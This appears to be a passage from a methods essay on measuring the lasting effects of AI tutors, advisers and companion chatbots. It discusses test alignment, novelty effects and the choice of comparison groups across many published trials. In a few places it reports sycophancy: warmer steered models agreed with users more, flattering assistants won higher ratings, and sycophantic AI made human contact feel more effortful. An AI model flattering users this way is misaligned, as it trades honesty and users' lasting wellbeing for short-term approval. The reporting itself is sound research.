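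The type of test may not account for the whole drop. The evaluations with standardised tests were mostly large studies of one program, Cognitive Tutor, in American school algebra. Effects were also smaller in large studies than in small ones, and in schools than in colleges and military training. Kulik and Fletcher found that none of these characteristics predicted the effect among evaluations with the same type of test, but nine studies are too few to rule much out.

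Better evidence comes from evaluations that gave the same students both study-written and standardised tests, because differences in students, teachers or program can't explain the gap between the two results. In a 1997 study of an early version of Cognitive Tutor, the effect was 0.99 SD on problem-solving tests written for the study and 0.36 SD on standardised tests. Later evaluations found effects of 0.71 and 0.18 SD, respectively, in seventh grade, and 0.28 and 0.13 SD in eighth grade.

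The specially written tests may exaggerate the benefit, because they consisted of the narrow class of problems that students had learned to solve. Kulik and Fletcher excluded evaluations whose tests reused questions from the program, but a test can resemble the practice material closely without copying it. Alternatively, the standardised tests may miss real learning. Cognitive Tutor taught students to work through problems in several steps, and many of the standardised tests were multiple choice.

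The same amount of learning also produces a smaller effect on a test that includes topics the program did not cover. Suppose a state examination has 50 questions and a program covers the topic of 10 of them. Students with the program get 6.5 of the 10 right on average, and other students get 5. If the SD on these 10 questions is 2, the effect is 0.75 SD. If the SD on the whole examination is 8, the same gain of 1.5 questions is an effect of only 0.19 SD.

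The right type of test depends on the purpose. A closely aligned test shows whether the program taught what it was meant to teach. A broad test shows how much the program improved mathematical ability overall, which is closer to what a school or an employer wants to know. A trial that reports both also gives some idea of how far the gain transfers.

In *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?*, Leite, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found an average effect of 0.27 SD in 18 studies from American schools. More than half of Kulik and Fletcher's evaluations came from colleges or military training, and their average for schools was 0.44 SD, so the two reviews are closer than their overall figures suggest. In the 2025 review, the type of outcome and whether researchers measured it immediately were among the characteristics most closely related to effect size.

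### Trials of AI tutors

Google and the British company Eedi tested a tutor built on a language model in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). The trial included 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools, who worked through short units of multiple-choice mathematics questions on Eedi's platform. The researchers randomly assigned students to receive either a prewritten hint or a text chat when they got the first question of a unit wrong. They then randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor or Google's LearnLM model. A human tutor approved, edited or replaced each message LearnLM drafted, changing at most two characters in 76% of the drafts.

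| Support after a mistake | Same question, second attempt | First question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|
| Prewritten hint | 65.4% right | 56.2% right |
| Human tutor | 91.2% right | 60.7% right |
| LearnLM with a human supervisor | 93.0% right | 66.2% right |

Students with a human tutor were 26 percentage points ahead of those with a hint on the question they had just discussed, but less than 5 points ahead on the next unit. LearnLM's lead over hints shrank from 28 points to 10. Success on the same question was therefore a poor guide to the size of the benefit on the next unit, although the three kinds of support ranked in the same order on both.

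The paper concludes that LearnLM's students gained a more durable and transferable understanding than those with human tutors alone. The evidence is suggestive at best. LearnLM's students led by 5.5 points on the next unit, with an interval from −1.4 to 12.4, so there may have been no difference. The transfer was also quite near by Barnett and Ceci's dimensions, since each unit built directly on the one before and the questions had the same form on the same platform. The trial did not retest students after a set delay. Eedi's *Launched* announces a larger trial with Google DeepMind, in which 1,525 students at ten schools will use an AI tutor over 12 weeks. The outcome will be their results on an assessment from another company, Renaissance.

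The measured gain in a World Bank trial in Nigeria depended on what the test covered. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a six-week program in which secondary-school students practised English with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. The program raised scores by 0.31 SD on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. Students who use a chatbot for six weeks should learn something about computers and AI even if their English doesn't improve. For English alone, the main outcome, the effect was 0.23 SD.

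In Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), 1,763 students in Sierra Leone either had ordinary mathematics lessons or spent about half their lessons working in pairs with a version of Gemini designed to guide them towards an answer. After eight weeks, the students with Gemini were 0.26 SD ahead on a test of the school curriculum, with a wide confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.49. A separate organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the test, which avoided one source of close alignment between the test and the intervention. Teachers planned and led the lessons with Gemini, so the result reflects the combined effect of Gemini and their teaching. Google's team writes that measuring sustained effects will require longer studies.

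The longest trial had the smallest effect. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Students who were behind in mathematics practised on Khan Academy, a website with exercises and videos, with an AI tutor named Khanmigo available beside each problem. On the school district's general benchmark test, they gained 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year more than students who had the usual remedial lessons. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that practice on Khan Academy without the AI would have had about the same effect.

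A broad test should show a smaller effect than one matched to the lessons, but this trial also differed from the others in other ways. Many students in the comparison group also used mathematics software, and students with Khanmigo rarely asked it for help. The median student sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Oreopoulos and Low also describe a single-class experiment in which AI help made students more likely to get the next question right. A week later, the effect on a short test was small and could have been zero.

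Delayed tests are harder to interpret when participants drop out before taking them. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a UK trial in which students who revised for science exams with the AI tutor Medly scored 0.33 SD higher than those who revised as usual. But 31% of the 929 students who took the first test never took the final one, and the dropout rate was higher in the comparison group (33%) than in the Medly group (28%). If different kinds of students dropped out of each group, the true effect could be larger or smaller than 0.33 SD.

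### Advice, writing and emotional support

Retention and transfer apply to any use of an assistant that is supposed to leave something behind, but what should last varies.

**Advice.** Suppose someone with credit card debt asks an assistant for a repayment plan. Retention is whether they owe less six months later than they would have without the advice. They don't need to remember the plan, since someone who has moved the debt to a cheaper loan goes on saving even if they have forgotten why they did it. Transfer is whether they handle the next decision better, for example by comparing the total cost of two car loans instead of the monthly payments. Researchers could test transfer by asking people who have used the assistant and people who haven't to judge an unfamiliar loan offer on their own. Transfer matters less if users will always have the assistant for such decisions.

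**Writing.** Contractor and Reyes measured both retention and transfer to some extent. Students with AI access wrote essays that were 0.34 SD better, and the essays they wrote without AI a week later, on the same topic but a different question, were still 0.24 SD better. The later essays show a lasting gain and some near transfer, but not that students had become better writers in general, because knowing more about gene editing helps with a second essay about gene editing. A test of broader transfer would have students write a job application or a report on a new subject some months later.

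Someone who panics before job interviews might turn to a chatbot for emotional support and learn from it to write down what they fear and check how likely it is. If they still do this before interviews a year later, they have retained the skill. If they also do it while waiting for medical results, without their phone, the skill has transferred.

Fade-out needs careful interpretation here because many people in distress recover without help. In a hypothetical trial, everyone starts with a score of 40 out of 100 on the WHO-5 well-being questionnaire. After a month, people with the chatbot average 56 and those without it average 46. After six months, both groups average 58. The 10-point difference has disappeared because the group without the chatbot caught up, while the chatbot group kept its gains. The chatbot group also felt better for part of those six months, which a hedonist would count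 as a real benefit. Measuring well-being only at the end would miss that benefit.

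## Novelty effects and other changes over repeated use

A system's effect can change as people keep using it. Students may work harder in their first weeks with a tutoring program because it is new, in which case a short trial would overstate the lasting benefit. A short trial would understate that benefit if their teacher needs a year to learn how to fit the program into lessons.

A novelty effect is a change in users' behaviour or outcomes that occurs because a system is new to them, and that fades as they get used to it. The change can be for the worse as well as the better, because some people distrust anything unfamiliar. Four other processes can produce similar patterns over time.

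| Process | What changes | Example | A way to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty effect | The attention or effort people give to something new | A student does extra exercises for the first fortnight | Compare new and experienced users in the same week |
| Habituation | The response to something repeated | An assistant's compliments stop giving pleasure | Vary the compliments and see whether the pleasure returns |
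| Learning to use the tool | The user's skill with the system | A programmer finds out which tasks to hand over | Compare new and experienced users on the same tasks |
| Growing dependence | How much users want the system, or how badly they do without it | Someone no longer feels able to write an email alone | Take the system away and compare them with people who never had it |
| Departure of dissatisfied users | Who is left in the data | People who dislike the assistant cancel it | Keep measuring the people who leave |

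Habituation is one way a novelty effect can fade, but the two are different. A novelty effect comes from the whole system being new, so every version of a new assistant may benefit from it. People habituate to particular things, such as a joke or a friendly tone, and they can start to do so years after first using the system if the developer adds a new feature.

When users leave, the average rating can change even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 50 users rate an assistant 80 out of 100 and another 50 rate it 40, so the average is 60. If half of the dissatisfied users leave, the average rises to about 67. A developer who looked only at current users might conclude that people had come to like the assistant more.

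Changes over repeated use can also cancel each other out. Suppose an assistant saves an experienced user 30 minutes a week. In week 1, a new user's enthusiasm adds 20 minutes to that saving and inexperience reduces it by 20, so the user saves 30. By week 4, enthusiasm adds only 5 minutes while inexperience still reduces the saving by 15, so the user saves 20. By week 10, both effects have disappeared and the user saves 30 again. Researchers would miss the dip if they measured only in weeks 1 and 10, and would see only a decline if they stopped in week 4.

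Comparing new and experienced users works best if researchers randomly assign each person's start date, because people who choose to start early may be keener or more skilled.

### The dispute over short and long studies

Education researchers were arguing about novelty in computer teaching by 1983. By then, James Kulik and two colleagues had combined 51 evaluations of computer-based teaching in secondary schools. On average, students taught with computers scored 0.32 SD higher on final exams, but the effect was smaller in longer studies. It was 0.56 SD in studies of up to four weeks, 0.30 SD in those of five to eight weeks, and 0.20 SD in longer ones.

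Richard Clark's *Reconsidering Research on Learning from Media* (1983) took this as a sign of novelty, arguing that students try harder with an unfamiliar machine and that the extra effort wears off. His broader claim was that a medium doesn't cause learning, just as a delivery truck doesn't improve the diet of the people whose groceries it carries. He attributed learning to the teaching method, which a teacher could often use without the computer.

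Novelty could produce numbers like these even if no student lost anything. Suppose students with a computer score 0.56 SD higher than other students on the first four weeks' material and have no advantage on later material. On an exam that gives equal weight to sixteen weeks of material, their lead would be about a quarter as large, or 0.14 SD, if the same students tend to do well on every part.

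Kulik and his colleagues accepted novelty as a possible explanation but pointed out that short experiments are also easier to control. Over a longer study, teachers may drift from the plan, and students in the comparison group may get some of the same teaching. Short studies may also use tests that match the teaching more closely. In a 1991 update covering 254 studies, Chen-Lin Kulik and James Kulik again found larger effects in studies of up to four weeks (0.42 SD) than in longer ones (0.26 SD).

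The figures can't settle the dispute because they compare different studies, rather than the same students at different times. The short studies may also have differed from the long ones in subject, software or test. Detecting a novelty effect requires following a group of users and a comparison group over time, and the results may show that the benefit grows with use instead of fading.

### A tutoring program with better results in its second year

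The research organisation RAND ran a two-year trial of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, a course that combines tutoring software with a textbook and classroom activities. It randomly assigned 73 high schools and 74 middle schools in seven US states to either this course or their existing algebra course. Teachers had four days of training, and RAND gave them no more support than a school would normally get.

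*The Role of Mastery Learning in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Sales and Pane, 2017) reports the effects on an algebra test at the end of each year, in standard deviations with 95% margins of error.

| Schools | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High schools | −0.10 ± 0.2 | 0.22 ± 0.2 |
| Middle schools | −0.03 ± 0.2 | 0.19 ± 0.3 |

A one-year trial would have found no benefit. In the second year, high-school students who took the course did about 0.2 SD better than the comparison group. The estimate for middle schools was similar but could easily be due to chance. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale*, a summary from the trial's funder, suggests that this uncertainty may be due to the smaller number of middle-school students.

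Even the high-school result is borderline. The funder calls it statistically significant, but the What Works Clearinghouse's US government review, *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (2026), does not, although it gives the trial's design its top rating.

There is better evidence that the two years differed. Sales, Prihar and colleagues analysed the high-school test question by question in *The Effect of an Intelligent Tutor on Performance on Specific Posttest Problems*. The estimated effect was better in the second year on all 32 questions, and a difference this large between the two years' average effects would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.001). The p-value may be too low, because their model does not allow for some schools improving more than others between the two years.

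Apart from a few who repeated algebra, the second year's students were new to the course, so it was as much of a novelty to them as to the first year's students. Their teachers and schools, however, had already used it for a year. If newness had made teachers more enthusiastic, the first year should have had the better results. Records from the software complicate the natural explanation that teachers learned to use the course well.

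### What the software recorded

Cognitive Tutor divides the course into units and the units into sections. Under mastery learning, students must master the skills in one section before moving to the next. But the software also promotes students who run out of problems before mastering the skills, and teachers can move a student to another section at any time.

*Mastery Learning in Practice* (Israni, Sales and Pane, 2018) examined the records of 4,460 students at 18 of the high schools that used the course. The first three rows below are for the median student, and the last three are shares of all sections students worked on.

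| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours on the software | 33.5 | 23.8 |
| Problems worked | 309 | 228 |
| Units worked | 9 | 10 |
| Sections mastered | 85% | 81% |
| Promoted by the software without mastery | 13% | 15% |
| Moved on by a teacher | 0.8% | 2.1% |

In the year with better results, students spent less time on the software, followed its mastery rule less closely and departed more often from the standard order of topics. Many schools in Texas, Kentucky and Michigan had asked for customised versions, usually to fit state standards or the timing of tests. Students did fewer problems overall than in the first year, but more of them reached the unit on equations with variables on both sides.

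Mastery fell much more in Texas, where the share of sections mastered dropped from 84% to 59%, than in the other states combined, where it went from 85% to 83%. Time on the software rose in three states, including Michigan and Louisiana.

Other evidence from the trial is mixed on whether breaking the mastery rule helps students, harms them or makes no difference. Israni and colleagues found that students whom a teacher had moved on at least once scored 0.15 SD lower than classmates with similar pretest scores and backgrounds. Teachers may have moved students who were struggling in ways the pretest missed, so this is weak evidence that moving them did harm.

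Sales and Pane asked whether the course did less for students whom the software often promoted without mastery. Nobody in the comparison schools used the software, so Sales and Pane used pretest scores and other background information to predict which students there it would have promoted often. They found that the course may have helped often-promoted students more than others. But these students also differed in other ways, including how much algebra they already knew, so promotion itself may not have been the reason.

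Several explanations for the better second year remain. Teachers may have got better at teaching the classroom lessons, which were meant to take up three days in five and which the software did not record. They may also have learned which students and topics benefited most from the software. Israni and colleagues raise this possibility when discussing time on the software, which varied slightly more between students in the second year. The effect is measured against comparison schools, which may have done worse in the second year, and the software's records don't cover them. Chance may also have made the first year look worse than it was, or the second look better.

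The trial tested the whole course, and the mastery rule was only one part of it. To find out whether the rule matters, researchers would have to randomly assign some classes to a version of the software without it.

The same problem could arise with an AI assistant in a workplace or a school. A company might test an assistant for three months, see no benefit and drop it before managers had worked out which tasks to use it for. If the company kept the assistant and results improved later, the usage records might not show why, because much of the change could be in how people organised their work around it.

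### Warm and cold models over four weeks

People's reactions to an assistant can change even when they use it on their own, without a teacher to adapt it for them. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,028 UK adults, who had a 5-to-10-minute conversation with an AI model every weekday for four weeks.

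All of them used the same underlying model, Llama-3.1-70B, but the researchers made it more or less "relationship-seeking" with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal activations while it produces a reply. Adding the vector made the model warmer, so that it joked, expressed feelings and talked about itself as a friend might, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant. Each participant was randomly assigned one of five strengths, from −1 to +1. Only this behaviour was meant to differ between groups, so the trial tested the effect of the behaviour rather than of a particular product.

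After every conversation, participants rated the model on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, they found the warm models (those with a positive strength) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By session 20 the lead was only 4 points. Ratings of the warm models had fallen by 0.17 points per session, and ratings of the cold ones had risen by 0.19. If both trends are straight lines, the lead in session s is

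lead = 11 − (0.17 + 0.19) × (s − 1).

By session 20, the warm models' calculated lead had shrunk by 6.8 points, from 11 to about 4. Higher ratings of the cold models account for 3.6 points of that loss, and lower ratings of the warm models for 3.2. Slightly more than half of the loss therefore came from people coming to like the cold models more, rather than tiring of the warm ones.

If the lines stayed straight, the lead would reach zero at s = 1 + 11 / 0.36, or about 31.6. People would then find the cold models more engaging from session 32, early in the seventh week. Rounding in the published figures alone could move the crossing to anywhere between sessions 29 and 34, and statistical uncertainty in the slopes would widen that range.

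There is little reason to expect straight lines, though. Kirk and colleagues chose a statistical model in which time has only a linear effect, so it would have produced straight lines whatever the true shape. Novelty and habituation usually fade quickly at first and then level off. Suppose the lead had instead followed the curve

lead = 3 + 8 × 0.896^(s − 1).

This also starts at 11 points and reaches 4 in session 20, but it never falls below 3. The table compares the two.

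| Session | Straight lines | Levelling off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 32 | −0.2 | 3.3 |
| 60 | −10.2 | 3.0 |

The two curves differ by less than two points during the trial and by 13 points after twelve weeks. Fitting a curve to the daily ratings might help choose between them, but only a longer trial could show whether people would come to prefer the cold models.

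The friendlier version's lead in first-session ratings was almost three times its lead four weeks later, which supports the worry that quick feedback overvalues a friendly manner. The early ratings still correctly predicted which version people would find more engaging after four weeks. People liked moderately warm models more than either the warmest or the coldest.

### Whether this was a novelty effect

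All the models were equally new to participants, so excitement about the study or about daily chats should have raised every group's ratings at first, without creating a difference between the groups. The warm models' lead shrank because people reacted differently to warm and cold models as they got to know them. People seem to have got used to the warm models' friendly manner, which is how Kirk and colleagues interpret the change. The rise in the cold models' ratings is harder to explain. People may have learned how to have better conversations with them, or stopped minding the tone.

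Dropout among dissatisfied users can't explain much of the pattern. About 91% of those who had at least one conversation stayed to the end, and the dropout rate did not differ between groups. However, participants were paid, so fewer of them left than would have in everyday use.

Participants did not find the warm models more helpful, and that comparison stayed stable over the month. They apparently tired of the warm manner but found the advice or information as useful as before. Evaluators would have missed this change if they had asked only about usefulness, and might have mistaken it for a loss of usefulness if they had asked only how engaging the model was.

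Steering the model to be warmer also raised its sycophancy score, from 37% at a strength of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, in a separate test that used a slightly wider range of strengths than the trial. Some of the warm models' early appeal may therefore have come from their agreeing with people.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the motivation to seek it out or continue. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes that no longer taste good. This distinction matters for judging growing dependence, because someone may return to an assistant more often while enjoying it less.

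Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how likeable and engaging people found the model. Their main measure of wanting was a weekly question about how sad participants felt that the week's conversations were over. People with warm models scored 6 points higher on this question than people with cold ones. Scores rose by about 2 points a week on average, and somewhat faster with warmer models. People with warm models also scored 6 points higher on how inclined they were to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their initial answers.

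Liking for the warm models fell while some signs of wanting rose. The researchers found this pattern in 23% of participants. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm model instead of a cold one, one more person will show the pattern.

The evidence that this is the beginning of dependence is weaker than it looks. The increase in sadness came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model, and people may feel sad when something ends even if they do not depend on it. The classification of individuals used only the direction of each person's trends, so someone whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly counted the same as someone with large changes. At the end of the trial, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, but this was not significantly more common with warm models than with cold ones. None of the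 measures shows whether people neglected other things to use the AI.

The trial also tested whether the warm models were good for people, using questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social connection before and after the four weeks. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. With warm rather than cold models, emotional health differed by 0.00 SD (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10).

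These intervals rule out all but small average effects over four weeks, but not larger effects on a vulnerable minority or effects that take longer to appear. The comparison is also between two kinds of AI, so it can't show that talking to an AI does nothing for people's health.

A second study offers a rough comparison with hardly any AI use. In it, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions about a month later. Participants in the two studies came from the same pool but were not randomly assigned between them. After adjusting for starting scores, people who had talked about emotional matters for four weeks had about the same emotional health as those who had one conversation. Those who had debated UK politics with the AI were about 0.09 SD better off. Within the four-week trial, where topics were assigned at random, emotional conversations left people 0.06 SD worse off than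 political ones. That difference is tiny, but it is the opposite of what one might expect from conversations about people's own problems.

People's mood straight after a conversation was 2.5 points higher with warm models than with cold ones, although this advantage also shrank over the month. Ratings of engagement were higher for warm models too, but scores on the health questionnaires four weeks later were no better with either kind. This is evidence that short-term measures can reward a behaviour with no measurable lasting benefit, but it doesn't show that they reward a harmful one.

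### Five days of personalised advice

Kirk and colleagues randomly gave half of their participants a model with memory of earlier chats. Memory made no difference to how engaging or likeable people found the model, though one might expect users to warm faster to an assistant that remembers them. Google DeepMind studied the effect of memory more closely in a five-day trial of relationship advice, described in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026). Participants talked to an AI model for 15 to 20 minutes a day about topics such as setting boundaries or showing appreciation. One group's model had no personal information, another's had summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third's had a profile based on a long questionnaire.

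Over the days, all three groups came to feel closer to the model and to find it more competent and useful. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session, or 0.6 points from the first session to the fifth. The groups' average closeness differed by no more than 0.06 points. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure affected these perceptions more than personalisation did.

The study assigned participants to groups at random, but it did not randomise how much they used the AI, since everybody used it every day. Participants may have become more positive because they were getting to know the model, because the later topics suited it better, or because they were answering the same questions for the fifth time. A group that had fewer conversations but answered the same questions would have helped to separate these explanations.

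The results also cover only the 992 people who finished all five sessions and passed at least one attention check, out of 1,107 who finished the first. This restriction kept the average from rising merely because unhappy participants left, but the trend describes only people who were willing to continue. Those who left might have grown less positive.

After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less willing to take the model's advice than people in the group without personalisation. The group with questionnaire profiles then caught up faster, closing about half of its initial gap by the fifth session. A one-day study would have overestimated how much personalisation discourages people from taking advice. People whose model remembered earlier chats also revealed more about themselves as the days passed, but they did not describe their conversations as more intimate than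 the other groups did.

Over the week, participants in the group without personalisation and the group with memory became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. The group with questionnaire profiles did not show the same fall for friends and experts. The study had no comparison group that did not use AI, so it is hard to say how much of the fall came from the conversations.

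Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues followed people for three weeks and reached the conclusion in the title of their 2026 paper, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*. Cheng and colleagues had found that people rate a flattering assistant more highly straight after using it. The three-week study adds a possible harm that builds up outside the conversations. Ratings of the assistant might even improve if friends seemed more tiring by comparison. A trial would probably have to last longer than three weeks to show whether people who find their friends less satisfying go on to see them less.

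## Choosing what the AI is compared with

People who start using an AI system often feel better a month later, but the system may not be the cause. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,284 new users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, over four weeks. On a scale from 0 to 10, their average life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 and their sleep quality from 4.38 to 5.02. They also became more satisfied with their relationships and left home slightly more often.

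The study had no comparison group, so other things could have caused these gains. People tend to look for help when they feel unusually bad, and many would have felt better a month later anyway. The users joined between January and June, when better weather may have led some of them to go out more. The results include only people who answered both surveys, and those who found Ash useless may have stopped opening it. Three of the four authors list an affiliation with Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash.

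A trial in Kenya shows how much a before-and-after comparison can overstate an AI's benefit. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly gave about half of 640 small-business owners an AI adviser. Average monthly profit in that group rose from about 19,000 Kenyan shillings to 26,000, or 37%. But profit in the group without the adviser rose from about 20,100 to 25,700 shillings, or 28%, so about 80% of the first group's increase would probably have happened without the AI. The typical business was only a year old, and young businesses that survive tend to grow. The rest of the increase could easily be due to chance.

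A before-and-after comparison can also hide a benefit. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that gave some students a well-being app called Flourish for six weeks of an autumn term. Those students' scores for flourishing, a broad measure of well-being, hardly changed, while scores in the group without the app fell slightly. The app may therefore have prevented a decline, which comparing its users' scores before and after would not show.

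### What each comparison can show

Since the size of a benefit depends on the alternative, researchers have to choose one, and each choice answers a different question.

| Comparison group | Question the trial answers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Are people better off with AI than without any? | Some people use AI anyway |
| Usual practice | What would change if people here were offered the system now? | Usual practice varies between places and changes quickly |
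| Search engine | Does a chatbot add anything to being able to look things up? | Many search engines now show AI-written answers |
| Active control | Does the system do more than another activity that takes similar time and effort? | The other activity may have effects of its own |
| Another version of the model | Which version serves users better? | Both could be better than no AI, or both worse |

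Time spent with an AI system could have been spent on something else. Economists call the value of the best alternative the opportunity cost. Suppose someone has 20 free minutes a day to improve their Spanish. To account for the opportunity cost, a study could compare average scores on a speaking test after three months between people who spent those minutes with the AI and people who spent them on the best alternative.

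| Use of the 20 minutes | Test score |
|---|---|
| No practice | 50 |
| Flashcards | 56 |
| Chatbot | 58 |
| Calls with a Spanish speaker | 63 |

Learners who use the chatbot score 8 points higher than they would with no practice and 2 points higher than they would with flashcards, but 5 points lower than they would with calls to Spanish speakers. Whether choosing the chatbot leaves a learner worse off therefore depends on the alternatives they have. A learner who knows no Spanish speakers can't make those calls, so they lose nothing by choosing the chatbot.

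The chatbot's 8-point advantage over no practice is the sum of its 2-point advantage over flashcards and the flashcards' 6-point advantage over no practice. A trial that finds little difference between a chatbot and an active control therefore doesn't show that the chatbot is useless, because both may help. To find out, researchers would also need to know how the control activity compares with doing nothing.

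Usual practice is the natural comparison for a school or company deciding whether to buy a system. It is less suitable for measuring how AI affects people, because many of them already use it. Suppose an assistant raises scores by 5 points, but 60% of the comparison group already use another that is just as good. The difference between the groups will be only 2 points. That is the right figure for the buyer, since most people would gain nothing new, but it greatly understates the effect of using an assistant compared with using none.

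A search engine is a useful comparison when researchers want to know whether an effect is specific to chatbots. In the study described earlier that compared ChatGPT, Google and an electronic textbook, the ChatGPT and Google groups both led the textbook group at first but lost that lead within three weeks. Without the Google group, researchers could easily have attributed the lost lead to something specific to AI.

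### Advice compared with a chat about hobbies

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also used a chatbot in their comparison group. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 UK adults to nine groups and had each person talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. In eight groups, people discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the groups differed in the instructions and personal information the model had. In the ninth, the control group, people talked about a hobby or interest.

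Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned to report whether they had followed the chatbot's advice and to answer questionnaires on mood, sleep, anxiety and other aspects of well-being. The researchers combined these answers into a single well-being score.

| Measure at follow-up | Personal advice | Hobby chat |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had followed the advice | 75.6% | 59.5% |
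| How much better followers than non-followers rated the advice for making them feel better (5-point scale) | 1.00 points | 0.98 points |
| How much more followers' well-being scores had improved than non-followers' | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Clinically meaningful worsening in depression or anxiety | about 6–8% | about 6–8% |

Someone who saw only the personal-advice column could have made a convincing case for or against AI advice. Three-quarters of people acted on what the AI told them, and those who did felt better for it, but perhaps one person in fourteen got worse.

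People in the control group who followed tips about their hobbies improved at least as much as those who followed personal advice, so the content of the personal advice probably wasn't the reason for the improvement. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, or some people may give researchers positive answers to every question. A similar share of each group got worse, which suggests that such scores worsen about this often over a few weeks whichever kind of advice people get. At follow-up, average well-being differed between the advice and hobby groups by only 0.02 points on the combined score, with an interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher.

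A difference of 16 percentage points in how many people followed the advice remains when the two groups are compared. However, it is based on what people said they did, and the groups received quite different kinds of advice, such as trying a new board game versus asking for a promotion.

Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 points lower on well-being than the hobby group. In their abstract, Luettgau and colleagues describe this as a temporary reduction caused by the advice. But talking about hobbies may instead have cheered people up, which is how they interpret the difference in their discussion section. A third group that had no conversation would have helped to show which explanation is right.

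The paper's full title adds that AI advice "does not improve their well-being", which is more than the trial can show. The trial found that 20 minutes of advice from GPT-4o did no more for people's well-being a few weeks later than 20 minutes of chat about hobbies with the same model. Both conversations may have helped a little, or neither may have helped. The trial also can't show whether talking to a friend or a doctor would have helped more.

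The eight advice groups also allowed comparisons between versions. When the model had personal information about the user, 77.7% of people followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not, and well-being at follow-up was 0.05 points higher (interval 0.01 to 0.08). This comparison would help a developer choose between the two versions, even though neither did better than a chat about hobbies.

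### Four studies of chatbots and social life

Studies of whether chatbots make people lonelier have used very different comparisons. Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI gave everyone ChatGPT and varied its form and the topics of conversation (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). Guingrich and Graziano compared the companion chatbot Replika with word games (*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, 2025). Cachia and colleagues compared the Flourish app with a waiting list. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and contacted them again about a year later (*Living with AI Companions*, 2026).

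| Study | People | Length | Compared with | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Other versions and topics | Small differences between versions |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | Word games | No detectable effect on loneliness or social health |
| Cachia and colleagues | 486 | 6 weeks | Waiting list | Loneliness fell slightly faster with the app |
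| Zhang and colleagues | 1,182, of whom 439 returned | About a year | No comparison group | People who used it more at follow-up had lower well-being |

Across the nine groups in the ChatGPT trial, people became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and spent slightly less time with other people. Every group used the chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The trial therefore can't show whether ChatGPT made people more or less lonely than they would otherwise have been.

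One trial was designed to compare text and voice versions of ChatGPT, but adjusting the results for daily use makes even that comparison harder. After the adjustment, people who spoke to ChatGPT ended up slightly less lonely than those who typed. But the version affected how long people used it, with averages of 4.4 minutes a day for text, 5.6 for a neutral voice and 6.2 for a more expressive one. A comparison at six minutes a day is therefore between typical voice users and unusually heavy text users, who may have been getting lonelier for other reasons. The groups were similar when the researchers assigned them, but adjusting for something that happened afterwards can undo that similarity. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text would avoid this problem.

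Guingrich and Graziano chose an active control that resembled using an AI companion. Both groups spent at least ten minutes a day alone, typing words into an app that had something new each day, offered small rewards and advertised a subscription. Any difference between the groups should therefore come from talking to a companion, not from a daily routine or the researchers' attention. Loneliness and social health did not differ detectably, but the analysis covered only 155 people, so the margin of error on a difference between the groups would be roughly 0.3 SD either way. The trial could have missed an effect as large as that of many education programs.

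The word games also provided a comparison for judging whether Replika was habit-forming. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika group said they had kept using it, while 62% of the other group had kept playing the games. Because the games themselves affected this outcome, Replika looks less habit-forming than it would have next to a dull task.

Guingrich and Graziano also describe an experiment by Chandra and colleagues with a usual-practice comparison. For five weeks, 89 people talked to a chatbot about personal matters every day, while 60 others used the internet and AI as they normally would. People in the first group grew more attached to the chatbot. This comparison shows the effect of adding daily personal conversations to people's usual use of AI, not the effect of AI itself.

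In the Flourish trial, students with the app reported more positive feelings by week six than students on the waiting list (a difference of 0.33 SD). They also reported small gains in belonging and resilience. Depression, anxiety and stress did not differ detectably between the groups. Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, so without a comparison group, the whole fall would have looked like an effect of the app.

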